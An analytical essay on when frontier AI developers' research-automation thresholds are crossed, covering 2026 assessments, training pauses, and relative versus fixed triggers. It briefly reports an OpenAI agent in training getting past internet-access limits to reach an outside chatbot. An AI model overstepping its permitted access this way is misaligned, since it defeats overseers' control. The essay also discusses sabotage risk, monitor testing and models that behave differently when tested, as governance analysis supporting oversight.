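If a new model usually arrives every six months and its safety work takes three, the safety work can keep up until the pace doubles (6 ÷ 3 = 2). If the safety work takes four months, the limit is only 1.5 times the usual pace. OpenAI's example of a four-week generation implies that a generation usually took about 20 weeks, so a fivefold limit would be right if its safety work took four weeks. If that work took eight weeks, OpenAI would start to fall behind at 2.5 times the old pace, long before it reached the Critical threshold.

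Neither company appears to have published such a calculation or any other derivation of its factor. In 2024, Anthropic explained how it had estimated the historical pace of progress, but not why the threshold should be twice that pace rather than 1.5 or three times.

Anthropic is also unlikely to have based its factor of two on a careful estimate of how much acceleration its staff could oversee. The company has revised nearly everything else about the trigger since 2024 but has always kept the doubling. Such an estimate would presumably have needed an update in that time, since by August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work, according to the Los Angeles Times. In its notes on the July revision, Anthropic gave the threshold a different purpose, to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. Oversight could still be working well when such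 a process began, and could also fail without one.

The difference between two and five is weaker evidence. It could mean that at least one company had not worked out the limits of its oversight, but it could also reflect the different responses the thresholds call for. OpenAI's Critical level calls for a halt, so the company has reason to set it higher than a threshold that mainly calls for plans and reports. In that case, the number would partly measure OpenAI's reluctance to stop.

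Without a published derivation, the stand-in explanation remains an assumption. It is plausible for OpenAI, which at least names failing oversight as the danger at the level where the fivefold figure applies. It fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic no longer gives the 2024 reason beside its threshold. It hardly applies to Google, whose current acceleration trigger has no number to explain.

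## What happened when the developers applied these thresholds?

Anthropic assessed several models in 2026 and decided each time that the model had not crossed its research-automation threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both said that AI plays a growing role in their own research, but that is not enough to determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

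Over the same months, OpenAI halted some of its training and Anthropic postponed a training run. They cited security, monitoring and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), not the speed of research.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic assessed | Decision | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not crossed | Could not do a junior researcher's job, though this was getting harder to rule out |
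| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | No advance on the company's best model | Comparison with the best model |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Not crossed | No sustained doubling caused by AI; could not replace the research staff |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Not crossed | Weaker than Mythos 5 on every automated test |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Not crossed | Same as for Mythos 5 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not crossed | Same as for Mythos 5 |
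| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed, but "uncertain" | Not close to replacing the research staff |
| 10 November | The company's overall progress | Threshold met | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

### A report written whatever the answer

In February, Anthropic still judged Opus 4.6 by the junior-researcher test. It had already warned with the previous model, Opus 4.5, that it was becoming difficult to rule this threshold out confidently.

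If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how the model might pursue harmful goals of its own and what the company had done about it. Anthropic wrote such an analysis anyway, because when it launched Opus 4.5 it had promised a "sabotage risk report" for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic called the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a catastrophe "very low but not negligible".

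The promise made a wrong answer matter less, because much of the required analysis would exist either way. It also gave Anthropic less reason to find out exactly how close Opus 4.6 was to the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with releasing the model but thought Anthropic's process for such judgements was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. By the time Opus 5 arrived, Anthropic had replaced the junior-researcher test.

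### How Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5

Under its new policy, Anthropic often first compares a new model with its most capable existing one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the report published with the model, concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the company's capabilities. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) relied on the fact that the model scored lower than Mythos 5.

This shortcut works for judging whether a model could replace researchers, since a weaker model is unlikely to do what a stronger one cannot. It works less well for judging the pace of progress, because a company's research could double in speed even as it releases a modest model, if its staff are using a better one that nobody outside the company has seen.

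Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relies mainly on staff experience to assess whether the model could replace researchers. Staff had used it extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. Anthropic gave no survey figures for this, and outsiders can't check the impression. However, replacing the entire research staff is such a high standard that a moderate error would not change the answer.

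Anthropic measured the pace of progress with its benchmark index, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Sonnet 3.5, released in June 2024, has a score of 130 on this scale. Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% confidence interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4).

Anthropic fits a line to the scores of successive frontier models and compares the recent slope with the earlier one. The slope had changed with Claude Mythos Preview, which came before Opus 5. Opus 5 was also above the old trend line, but Anthropic did not think it showed a further change in slope, and said the picture was "not conclusive".

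Opus 5 could not have changed the slope, because Anthropic classed it as a non-frontier model and left it out of the calculation. Its score was nominally a record, but the exclusion is reasonable because its 0.8-point lead over Mythos 5 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

The same uncertainty makes a change of pace hard to detect over a short period. Suppose the index normally rises by 15 points a year and Anthropic compares two models released six months apart, so the true gain is 7.5 points. If each score could be off by four points, and the errors are independent, the measured gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 points. The apparent pace would range from about a quarter of the true pace to almost twice it. Using more models narrows the range, but building them takes time.

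Anthropic also had internal measures, which combined estimates of staff productivity with data on how much staff used AI and what they produced. It published only some of these, for competitive reasons. They showed a "meaningful acceleration", mostly in engineering work and less in research judgement, but no sustained doubling of progress because of AI. Anthropic would also have expected staff to take up Opus 5 with unusual enthusiasm if the model had been a big step forward in practice, and they had not.

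### Tests that no longer rule anything out

Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks as well. If a model failed them, it almost certainly lacked the skills to speed up research much. But a model that passed might still be a poor researcher, so the tests could provide reassurance only while models kept failing them.

Opus 5 beat the highest human thresholds on all tasks except a forecasting task and writing a new compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It passed 81% of the complex compiler tests, short of the 90% threshold. On one of the tasks where it beat the threshold, it made a piece of code run about 449 times as fast. Anthropic considers a 300-fold improvement equivalent to 40 hours of human effort. Anthropic still reports the results but no longer bases its decision on them.

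Another experiment in the same system card shows why high scores on short tasks can mislead. Opus 5 has a slightly higher index score than Mythos 5, but an early version of it did worse on a longer project. Anthropic gave models 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. The early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and nothing the second, after getting stuck checking its own work.

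Three runs are too few to rank the models, and designing proteins is not AI research. But a model that spends hours on unnecessary checks would have the same trouble on any long project, and a benchmark of short tasks might never show it.

Anthropic's evidence on the pace of progress for Opus 5 covered only what it had already observed. Its policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, but the system card's section on AI research contains no forecast.

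### Just under a doubling

In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures.

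Anthropic's public statement was therefore true, but it did not show how close the number was to two. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

Anthropic's policy counts a doubling in the pace of progress only if automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of it, so the cause of the speed-up mattered as much as its size. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI explained the speed-up in 2025, but it believed AI had been a key factor in the faster progress since then.

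Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reported that the model was "far from substituting" for the company's researchers. Anthropic's internal measures still showed no sustained doubling in pace because of AI, and the company reported that external test results were consistent with this. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists estimates of at least 1.5 times the old pace in the Opus 5.5 card, about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model, and about 1.9 times in METR's November report.

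These numbers come from different methods and sets of models, so they may not show a steady climb. The 1.97 that METR calculated for July is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published later. METR's 1.9 includes models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and then continued at its previous rate.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic publishes its verdicts in the system cards of models it releases, so the strongest evidence of acceleration may come from models that have no public card.

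On two other parts of Anthropic's test, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further gains. Staff who used the best internal model estimated twice the productivity gain that others had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, although METR gave such polls little weight.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the redacted material. She summarizes the policy as comparing current progress with the fastest past rate and judging whether AI could plausibly explain the difference.

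The policy also compares the pace of progress with the pace expected without AI, and on that comparison METR's central estimates fall short of a doubling. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, other causes account for 0.18. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.18 times the earlier pace, and 1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6. At the upper end of METR's interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives just over 2. Cotra's conclusion is still possible, because the estimates are very uncertain and the policy also counts an expected doubling, but METR's central estimates alone do not establish it.

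Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was more cautious. In the post that ETV Bharat carried, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic changed its position over three stock-market filings. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

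The day before that last filing, Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

Anthropic's policy allows this, and a forecast can give earlier notice than benchmark scores. But the filing does not identify the future models, specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or give a date. Anthropic also kept METR from publishing some evidence, including forecasts for future models.

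Outsiders could argue about the benchmark trend for months, but Anthropic settled the question with a forecast they could not examine. The secrecy did not make the company look safer here, because the forecast led it to declare the threshold met. But outsiders would find it equally hard to check a forecast that acceleration would soon stop.

### How Claude can lead a quarter of the research

Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, another reason to treat the figure with care.

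The index measures who leads the work, whereas the threshold depends on how fast models improve. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% as before, research would take 74% as long, making it 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Even on these generous assumptions, Claude would have to do half the work for the pace to double.

The share of work that Claude leads can also rise without saving any time. If Claude runs hundreds of minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, its share grows, but the important work takes as long as before. People may also spend some of the time they save checking Claude's results.

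Conversely, AI can speed up research that it does not lead, as when a scientist chooses an experiment and Claude writes the code. Such help may partly explain why METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.35 in the simple case, and the index would miss much of it. The index cannot be converted directly into a rate of progress. It could still be a useful leading indicator, since a company that hands over a growing share of its research to AI is probably getting closer to automating it.

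### OpenAI's research intern and Google's early signs

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its own goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is working towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

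Neither goal is a level in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework's High level depends on whether AI helps every researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. An AI intern that needs someone to define each task and check the result might help much less than that. But a company can run many copies at once, so even an intern could have a large effect if its work were easy to check.

OpenAI estimated that in October its agents still failed most research tasks that take four to eight hours. An AI intern that handles tasks lasting days therefore probably does so only for some kinds of work, or fails often.

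OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra was for cybersecurity. OpenAI rates self-improvement separately, and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its first warning about the model, published on 7 August, did not give Astra a level for it. Both abilities draw on programming skill, so a model that is very good at hacking may also be useful for research. But finding a weakness in software usually has a clear test of success, which choosing a promising research direction lacks.

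Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

The releases do not show whether Google had reached either of its research-automation levels, because reaching one would not have required a halt. Kilpatrick's early signs may have counted towards the holistic assessment in Google's October safety report, but the framework gives no figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would be enough to reach a level.

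### The same progress with two baselines

The research institute Epoch AI found that its capability index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Whether that is close to a doubling depends on which version of Anthropic's policy is used. The illustration below sets the earlier pace at 10, which makes the later pace 19.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy compared progress with that of 2018 to 2024. If 10 is a reasonable estimate of the pace in those years, double that pace would be 20, and the pace after April 2024 is just below that.

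Since July 2026, the threshold has also depended on what caused the increase. If AI contributed little to research before late 2025, the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI is 19, and the threshold is double that, or 38. If AI was already responsible for most of the increase in 2024, the faster period can't serve as the baseline, so the fastest unassisted pace is 10 and the threshold is 20.

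The choice matters more if progress speeds up again. METR measured Anthropic's recent acceleration against a period that began in March 2024, almost exactly when Epoch's faster trend started. The last row of the table is calculated as if the whole field sped up by the same factor of 1.9 after October 2025.

| Period | Pace | Compared with a baseline of 10 | Compared with a baseline of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
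| Before April 2024 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| April 2024 to October 2025 | 19 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| After October 2025 (assumed) | 36 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

The assumed pace is far beyond a doubling with the older baseline, but still just short of one with the newer baseline. This is only an illustration, because Epoch's index covers the whole field while METR's figure covers one company on a different index, so the two can't properly be multiplied. But it shows that rewriting the baseline can matter more than the measurement errors that Anthropic and METR have tried hard to reduce.

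### Why work stopped in 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic offer another kind of evidence, since they show what actually made developers slow down.

| When | Work stopped or postponed | Stated reason | Safety work before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 7 August | OpenAI: internal work with Astra that lacked stricter security | Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities | Meet the stricter security requirements |
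| Two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | A security incident and the early findings on Astra | Strengthen and attack-test research environments; expand monitoring |
| On hold as of 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Too little evidence about model behaviour and safeguards | Train and test on a smaller scale; gather more evidence of alignment |
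| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training got past limits on internet access | Find the cause; block the route in two independent layers |
| November to at least January | Anthropic: initial training of its next frontier model | Security and alignment needed improvement | Make enough progress to satisfy the company |

None of the stated reasons for the pauses is that AI had made research too fast, but a capability threshold did contribute to the first pause. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it introduced stricter controls. It then paused only the activities that did not meet them, so safety readiness determined which work could continue.

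Readiness also determined how long the work stopped. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not resume training runs until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

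Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI set numbers for some of the new requirements. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something worrying. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that a likely serious security violation was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. For the largest run, however, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment", and outsiders could not tell how much would be enough.

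The September stop was the one most directly linked to a failed safeguard, because an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network settings. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days while it investigated and repaired the problem. The breach was fairly minor, but the stop lasted longer than OpenAI took to detect and contain it, because the company had learned that its barriers were weaker than it had thought.

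The immediate causes of these pauses were cyber capabilities and actual security failures, which are easier to recognise than a change in the pace of research. The pauses therefore do not show what OpenAI would have done if its research had sped up fivefold without any incident. Customers, governments and staff also put pressure on a company after a visible failure, but they may not when its safety work is slowly falling behind.

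OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the 18 November document that set out its stage-by-stage safety reviews, also states the more general principle that OpenAI's ability to understand, align and secure its models "must stay ahead" of their capabilities. It gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

This requirement is close to a relative reading, but it applies to individual models and their safeguards. OpenAI did not say how far ahead its safety work must be, or link the requirement to the self-improvement levels in its framework.

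Anthropic's delay is the best case for separating readiness from incidents as reasons for delay, because no incident prompted it. The company wanted at least six more weeks to better protect the new model's weights and improve the model's alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, less than three weeks after Anthropic declared that it had met its research-automation threshold. He did not give the threshold as the reason, and Anthropic's policy did not require the company to stop. The expected acceleration may still have influenced the decision, since it would leave less time for safety work on later models.

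Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's research is moving at 1.9 times its earlier pace, its researchers now make as much progress in six weeks as they did in about eleven weeks before. Postponing one training run does not necessarily stop that progress, because researchers can keep improving their methods and use them in January.

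## What would a relative reading of each threshold change?

On a relative reading, a developer crosses its research-automation threshold when its safety work can't keep up with the improvement in its models. Some developers would then cross the threshold without speeding up, while others could triple their pace and stay below it. None of the three policies defines its threshold this way, although OpenAI has come close in some recent statements and proposals.

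### A simple relative trigger

Under one illustrative rule, a developer crosses the threshold if its models will reach the next level that needs new safeguards before the developer can specify, build and verify them.

Suppose the next level is 12 months away at the baseline pace. If progress speeds up, the level arrives sooner, and the safeguards are late whenever

speed-up > 12 ÷ months needed for the safeguards

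The table compares this limit with fixed limits of two and five, the factors that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

| Time needed for safeguards | Safeguards are late above | A fixed limit of 2 comes | A fixed limit of 5 comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 0.8-fold, so they are late with no acceleration | Too late | Too late |
| 9 months | 1.33-fold | Too late | Too late |
| 4 months | 3-fold | Too early | Too late |
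| 2 months | 6-fold | Too early | Too early |

At 1.5 times the baseline pace, the next level arrives in eight months. A developer that needs nine months for its safeguards will finish them a month late, without having reached either fixed limit. At 2.5 times the baseline pace, the level arrives in just under five months, which is enough time for a developer that needs four, even though its pace has more than doubled.

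If safety work also doubles in speed, the nine months shrink to 4.5 and the limit rises from 1.33-fold to 2.67-fold.

Under this rule, a developer could also cross the threshold by starting its safety work late. Suppose it is 12 months from the capability level and the safety work takes nine months. If it delays that work for four months, the level will be eight months away and the work will still take nine. The developer will then have crossed the threshold, even though its models have improved no faster than before.

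### How the six triggers would change

The next table applies the rule to each company's two triggers. This assumes that the burden is on the developer to prove its safeguards will be ready.

| Present trigger | When the relative trigger would apply | What the developer would have to show | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: models could replace the research staff | Earlier if protections are behind; never if they are ready first | Protections will work before models can replace the staff | Working protections |
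| Anthropic: doubled progress | Earlier if safeguards need more than half the baseline wait; later if they need less | Safeguards will be ready at the current pace | Finished safeguards or slower progress |
| OpenAI: High | Earlier if safety investments are behind; otherwise later or never | Investments will be complete before the Critical level | Investments back on schedule |
| OpenAI: Critical | Earlier if safety work takes more than a fifth of the 2024 time between generations | Safety work keeps up with every generation | No backlog, and enough time between generations to avoid a new one |
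| Google: acceleration | Unclear, because Google gives no number to compare it with | Safeguards will be ready at the current pace | Finished safeguards or slower progress |
| Google: automation | Earlier if security is behind; never if it is ready first | Security and a safety case will be ready before models can replace research teams | Completed security and an accepted safety case |

### Anthropic's two routes

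Anthropic now decides whether models could replace its research staff by looking at what the models can do. On a relative reading, it would compare when models could replace the staff with when its protections will work. Its plan for this threshold includes unconventional research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. If models could replace the staff in 18 months and that research needs 24, Anthropic would cross the threshold today. If the research and the other protections needed only 12 months, Anthropic would not cross the threshold even when models could replace everyone.

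Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold. When a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic has to give an outside reviewer an almost complete copy and ask for public comments within 30 days. If the threshold depended on readiness, a model would not cross it as long as Anthropic believed its own safeguards were ready, and Anthropic would not have to let an outside reviewer check them.

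A relative reading could settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold of a doubled pace of progress. The present wording leaves this open because METR's interval for the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, extends both below and above two. If Anthropic's safeguards took nine months in the example above, the limit would be 1.33, below the whole interval. If they took four months, the limit would be three, above the whole interval. If they took six, the limit would still be two, and the answer would depend on how well Anthropic knew the time its safety work needed.

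With a relative trigger, the cause of the acceleration would no longer matter, since safety staff have less time whether AI or a bigger budget for chips brings the next level closer. Anthropic would not have to estimate how fast progress would be without AI. But the threshold would no longer be specifically about research automation, because a company could cross it by buying chips while people did all the research.

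Under a relative reading, Anthropic could also cross its threshold when AI only offsets a slowdown, a case it excluded in July 2026. The pace stays at 1, so the next level is still 12 months away, and safeguards would be late if they needed 15 months but on time if they needed nine. Heavy use of AI could make the safety work take longer, though. If checking AI-written research for signs of manipulation added four months to the nine, the safeguards would need 13 months, and Anthropic would cross the threshold even though the pace hadn't changed.

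### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI already treats High partly as a deadline for progress on the safety investments it needs at Critical. A relative version would compare the time left before Critical with the time those investments still require. Suppose OpenAI expects to reach Critical 18 months after High but needs 24 months to complete the investments. If it has not started on them, it would cross the relative trigger six months before reaching High.

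This version would spare OpenAI from reconstructing how its researchers worked in 2024, but it would need a list of investments with completion dates. OpenAI describes these investments only in broad terms, as safety research, operations and security.

For OpenAI's Critical threshold, the relative limit depends on how long the company spends on safety work for each generation of models. A generation took 20 weeks in 2024, so if safety work takes eight weeks, the limit is 2.5 times the 2024 pace, half the present figure of five times.

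The gap matters because unfinished work would accumulate. At five times the 2024 pace, a generation takes four weeks, so a team that needs eight weeks for each one falls another four weeks behind every time. After six months, the team would have done 26 of the 52 weeks of work its models needed. OpenAI might not be sure until then that the acceleration had lasted "several months".

A second team working in parallel would raise the limit to five. Each model would still need eight weeks of safety work, and OpenAI would have trained two newer generations by the time one team finished. The arrangement would be safe only if OpenAI kept those newer models under strict control until the safety work on them was complete.

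The end of OpenAI's halt already depends on safety readiness. The halt would not apply if the company had specified adequate safeguards and controls before reaching Critical. On the figures above, a relative reading would therefore matter most between 2.5 and five times the 2024 pace, where safety work would be falling behind but the fivefold indicator would not yet apply.

### Google's acceleration and automation levels

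Google gives no figure for how much faster "substantially" is. Under a relative reading, an acceleration would be substantial if Google's safeguards could not keep up with it. The limit would vary with the state of those safeguards, but outsiders would know what Google was trying to judge.

The relative rule also depends on a forecast, whereas a model now reaches the acceleration level only after it "has been used" to speed up AI development. If tests suggested that a new model would bring the next level within six months, but safeguards for that level would take nine months, Google could declare the threshold crossed before its researchers had started using the model.

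To make that comparison, Google would need to know which safeguards the next level requires. Google writes that it can't always anticipate this and may settle on specific measures only when a model reaches a level. Until it has chosen its safeguards, it can hardly estimate how long they will take. A strict rule would count a company without an estimate as unready, while a lenient rule would apply only once the company had an estimate, and so might never apply.

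For the automation level, Google recommends RAND's security level 4, which may involve isolating model weights and strengthening the security of data centres. If models could replace Google's research teams in 24 months and this security took 30 months to put in place, Google would cross the relative trigger now. AI might speed up the software part of the security work, but it would probably speed up much less of the construction. Capabilities could therefore get further ahead of security even if AI were equally good at both kinds of research.

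The restriction could also end while security is still weak. Google may accept a model's security as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Three companies with equally weak security could each pass that test. A relative trigger would therefore have to compare safeguards with the danger rather than with rivals' safeguards.

### Can anyone measure readiness?

A relative trigger requires an estimate of how long safety work will take, which is hard to make when nobody is sure what the work involves. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which protections future models will need, and that developers may have very different ideas of good protection.

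Choosing a speed limit over a readiness test does not avoid the measurement problem, because research acceleration is also hard to measure. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty when it revised its threshold in July 2026.

Still, a relative trigger combines two uncertain estimates. Suppose Anthropic's best guess is that the next level is 12 months away, with a range of eight to 18, and that safeguards will take nine months, with a range of seven to 14. The ratio of time available to time needed is then 8 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.57 on the most pessimistic figures, so the safeguards would arrive too late, and 18 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.57 on the most optimistic.

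With a range that wide, whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold could depend on who has the burden of proof. If Anthropic had to show that its safeguards would almost certainly be ready, it would already have crossed the threshold. If critics had to show that the safeguards would almost certainly be late, Anthropic could more than double its pace before crossing it.

Monitorability is one of the parts of readiness that are easier to measure. OpenAI defines it as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that states its intention to cheat in its reasoning is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

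Testers could plant 100 examples of misbehaviour and count how many the monitors catch. Even if the monitors caught all 100, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that it was below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 examples without a single miss. The examples would also have to resemble what a model might really do, and a model that recognised the test might behave differently.

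Such a test shows whether monitoring works now, so it can help a company decide whether to release a model or continue training. It doesn't show how many months the next set of safeguards will take. To judge that, the company could compare its past estimates with how long the work actually took. If its last three projects each took twice as long as planned, it should not rely on a nine-month estimate for the next one.

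### Who would judge it?

A developer could delay crossing a relative threshold by overrating its readiness. In the example, cutting safety work from four months to two by skipping tests would raise the limit from three to six without making any model safer. The developer could also redefine the next level to be 18 months away instead of 12, which would raise the limit for nine months of safety work from 1.33 to two.

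Developers also judge their own speed, so a fixed limit doesn't remove this conflict of interest. Anthropic chose its own index and based its November declaration on forecasts that outsiders could not see. But overrating safeguards is probably easier to hide than misjudging speed. Outsiders can run their own tests on released models and compare the trends, but they may not learn that a safeguard was weak until it fails.

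OpenAI has designed some internal checks on this kind of overconfidence. On 28 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement-learning runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. The paper treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new capabilities are hard to predict, which makes the arguments less rigorous than those for aircraft or nuclear power.

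The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 describes the checks in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After a team argues that its training run is safe, another employee looks for gaps in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report. The team must reply, and then senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.

A veto protects more strongly than a vote, because people who want to continue cannot outvote a single objector. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and all of them could lose out from a delay. The guidelines do make a run's senior leader answerable for its safety case in performance reviews, which gives at least one person a reason to be careful.

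Anthropic has stricter independence rules for the reviewers of its Risk Reports. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in the company, and its reputation and income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewers' comments do not bind Anthropic, though. The company writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to argue that their systems were safe, and whether those arguments were good enough. These third parties could also apply a relative trigger, since they would already be judging readiness.

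### What a fixed limit does better

A fixed limit is easier to agree on in advance, because two rivals could promise not to exceed twice a past pace of progress without revealing anything about their safeguards. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a similar agreement among developers, backed by a new organisation, to limit how much AI capabilities could grow each year.

Relative limits would be harder to negotiate. One company might be allowed a speed-up of 1.33 and its better-prepared rival a speed-up of 3. That would reward investment in safety, but the company with the lower limit would have to trust its rival's account of its safeguards.

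A fixed limit would also be easier for outsiders to check, but this advantage is partly theoretical for now because there is no agreed way to measure speed. OpenAI has published the history of its models' perplexity to help establish a shared measure. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that the figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

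A fixed limit also fails to detect safeguards that are already late. If the safeguards need 15 months and the next level is 12 months away at the developer's usual pace, they will be three months late, and neither a twofold nor a fivefold limit would reveal it.

All three frameworks have some release conditions that depend on safeguards, and supporters of a fixed limit could reply that these cover this case. But those conditions generally apply once a model has reached a dangerous level. Until then, the developer can keep improving its models while safety work falls further behind. It may choose to stop, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, but stopping by choice is less reliable than having committed to stop when competitors are close.

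A relative trigger fails in the opposite situation, because it sets no upper limit on the speed of AI progress. If AI cut nine months of safety work to four weeks, the developer could make about a year's progress every month without crossing the threshold. Governments and the people who defend computer networks would have very little time to adapt.

OpenAI gives a further reason not to rely on readiness alone. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, says people might be unable to control AI far beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. It therefore proposes limiting how much smarter than people AI may become, as well as requiring safeguards.

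### Combining speed and readiness

The simplest combination is a fixed speed limit with a readiness condition. A developer that exceeds the limit can continue only after showing that its safeguards will be ready. The four cases below use a speed limit of two and the same 12-month wait.

| Speed-up | Time until the next level | Time needed for safeguards | Over the speed limit? | Safeguards late? |
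|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 15 months | No | Yes |
| 1.5 | 8 months | 9 months | No | Yes |
| 2.5 | 4.8 months | 4 months | Yes | No |
| 2.5 | 4.8 months | 9 months | Yes | Yes |

This combination stops only the developer in the last row. In the third row, the developer exceeds the speed limit, passes the readiness check and continues. In the first two rows, safeguards are late but nobody checks them, because the speed limit hasn't been reached. Adding a readiness condition therefore prevents unnecessary stops but leaves the fixed limit's main weakness in place.

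A rule that stops developers who fail either test would catch the first two cases, but it would also stop the developer in the third row, whose safeguards are on time. That may be justified if the main worry is that society cannot adapt. However, the rule would also give developers less reason to improve their safeguards, since good ones would no longer let them exceed the speed limit.

A better combination would check readiness regularly at any speed and use the speed limit to bring in outside reviewers. A developer whose safeguards were late would have to stop, whatever its pace. A developer with good safeguards could exceed the speed limit, but only if the outside reviewers agreed with its assessment of them. This would also solve the problem with Anthropic's policy, where a purely relative trigger could let a confident company avoid outside review.

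OpenAI's safety cases would provide much of the regular check, because they cover frontier reinforcement learning whether or not research has sped up. According to 华尔街见闻, training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. OpenAI would also have to start its plan to pause all affected training if it found a new problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a security flaw. The restriction would depend on the state of the safeguards, even in the middle of a run.

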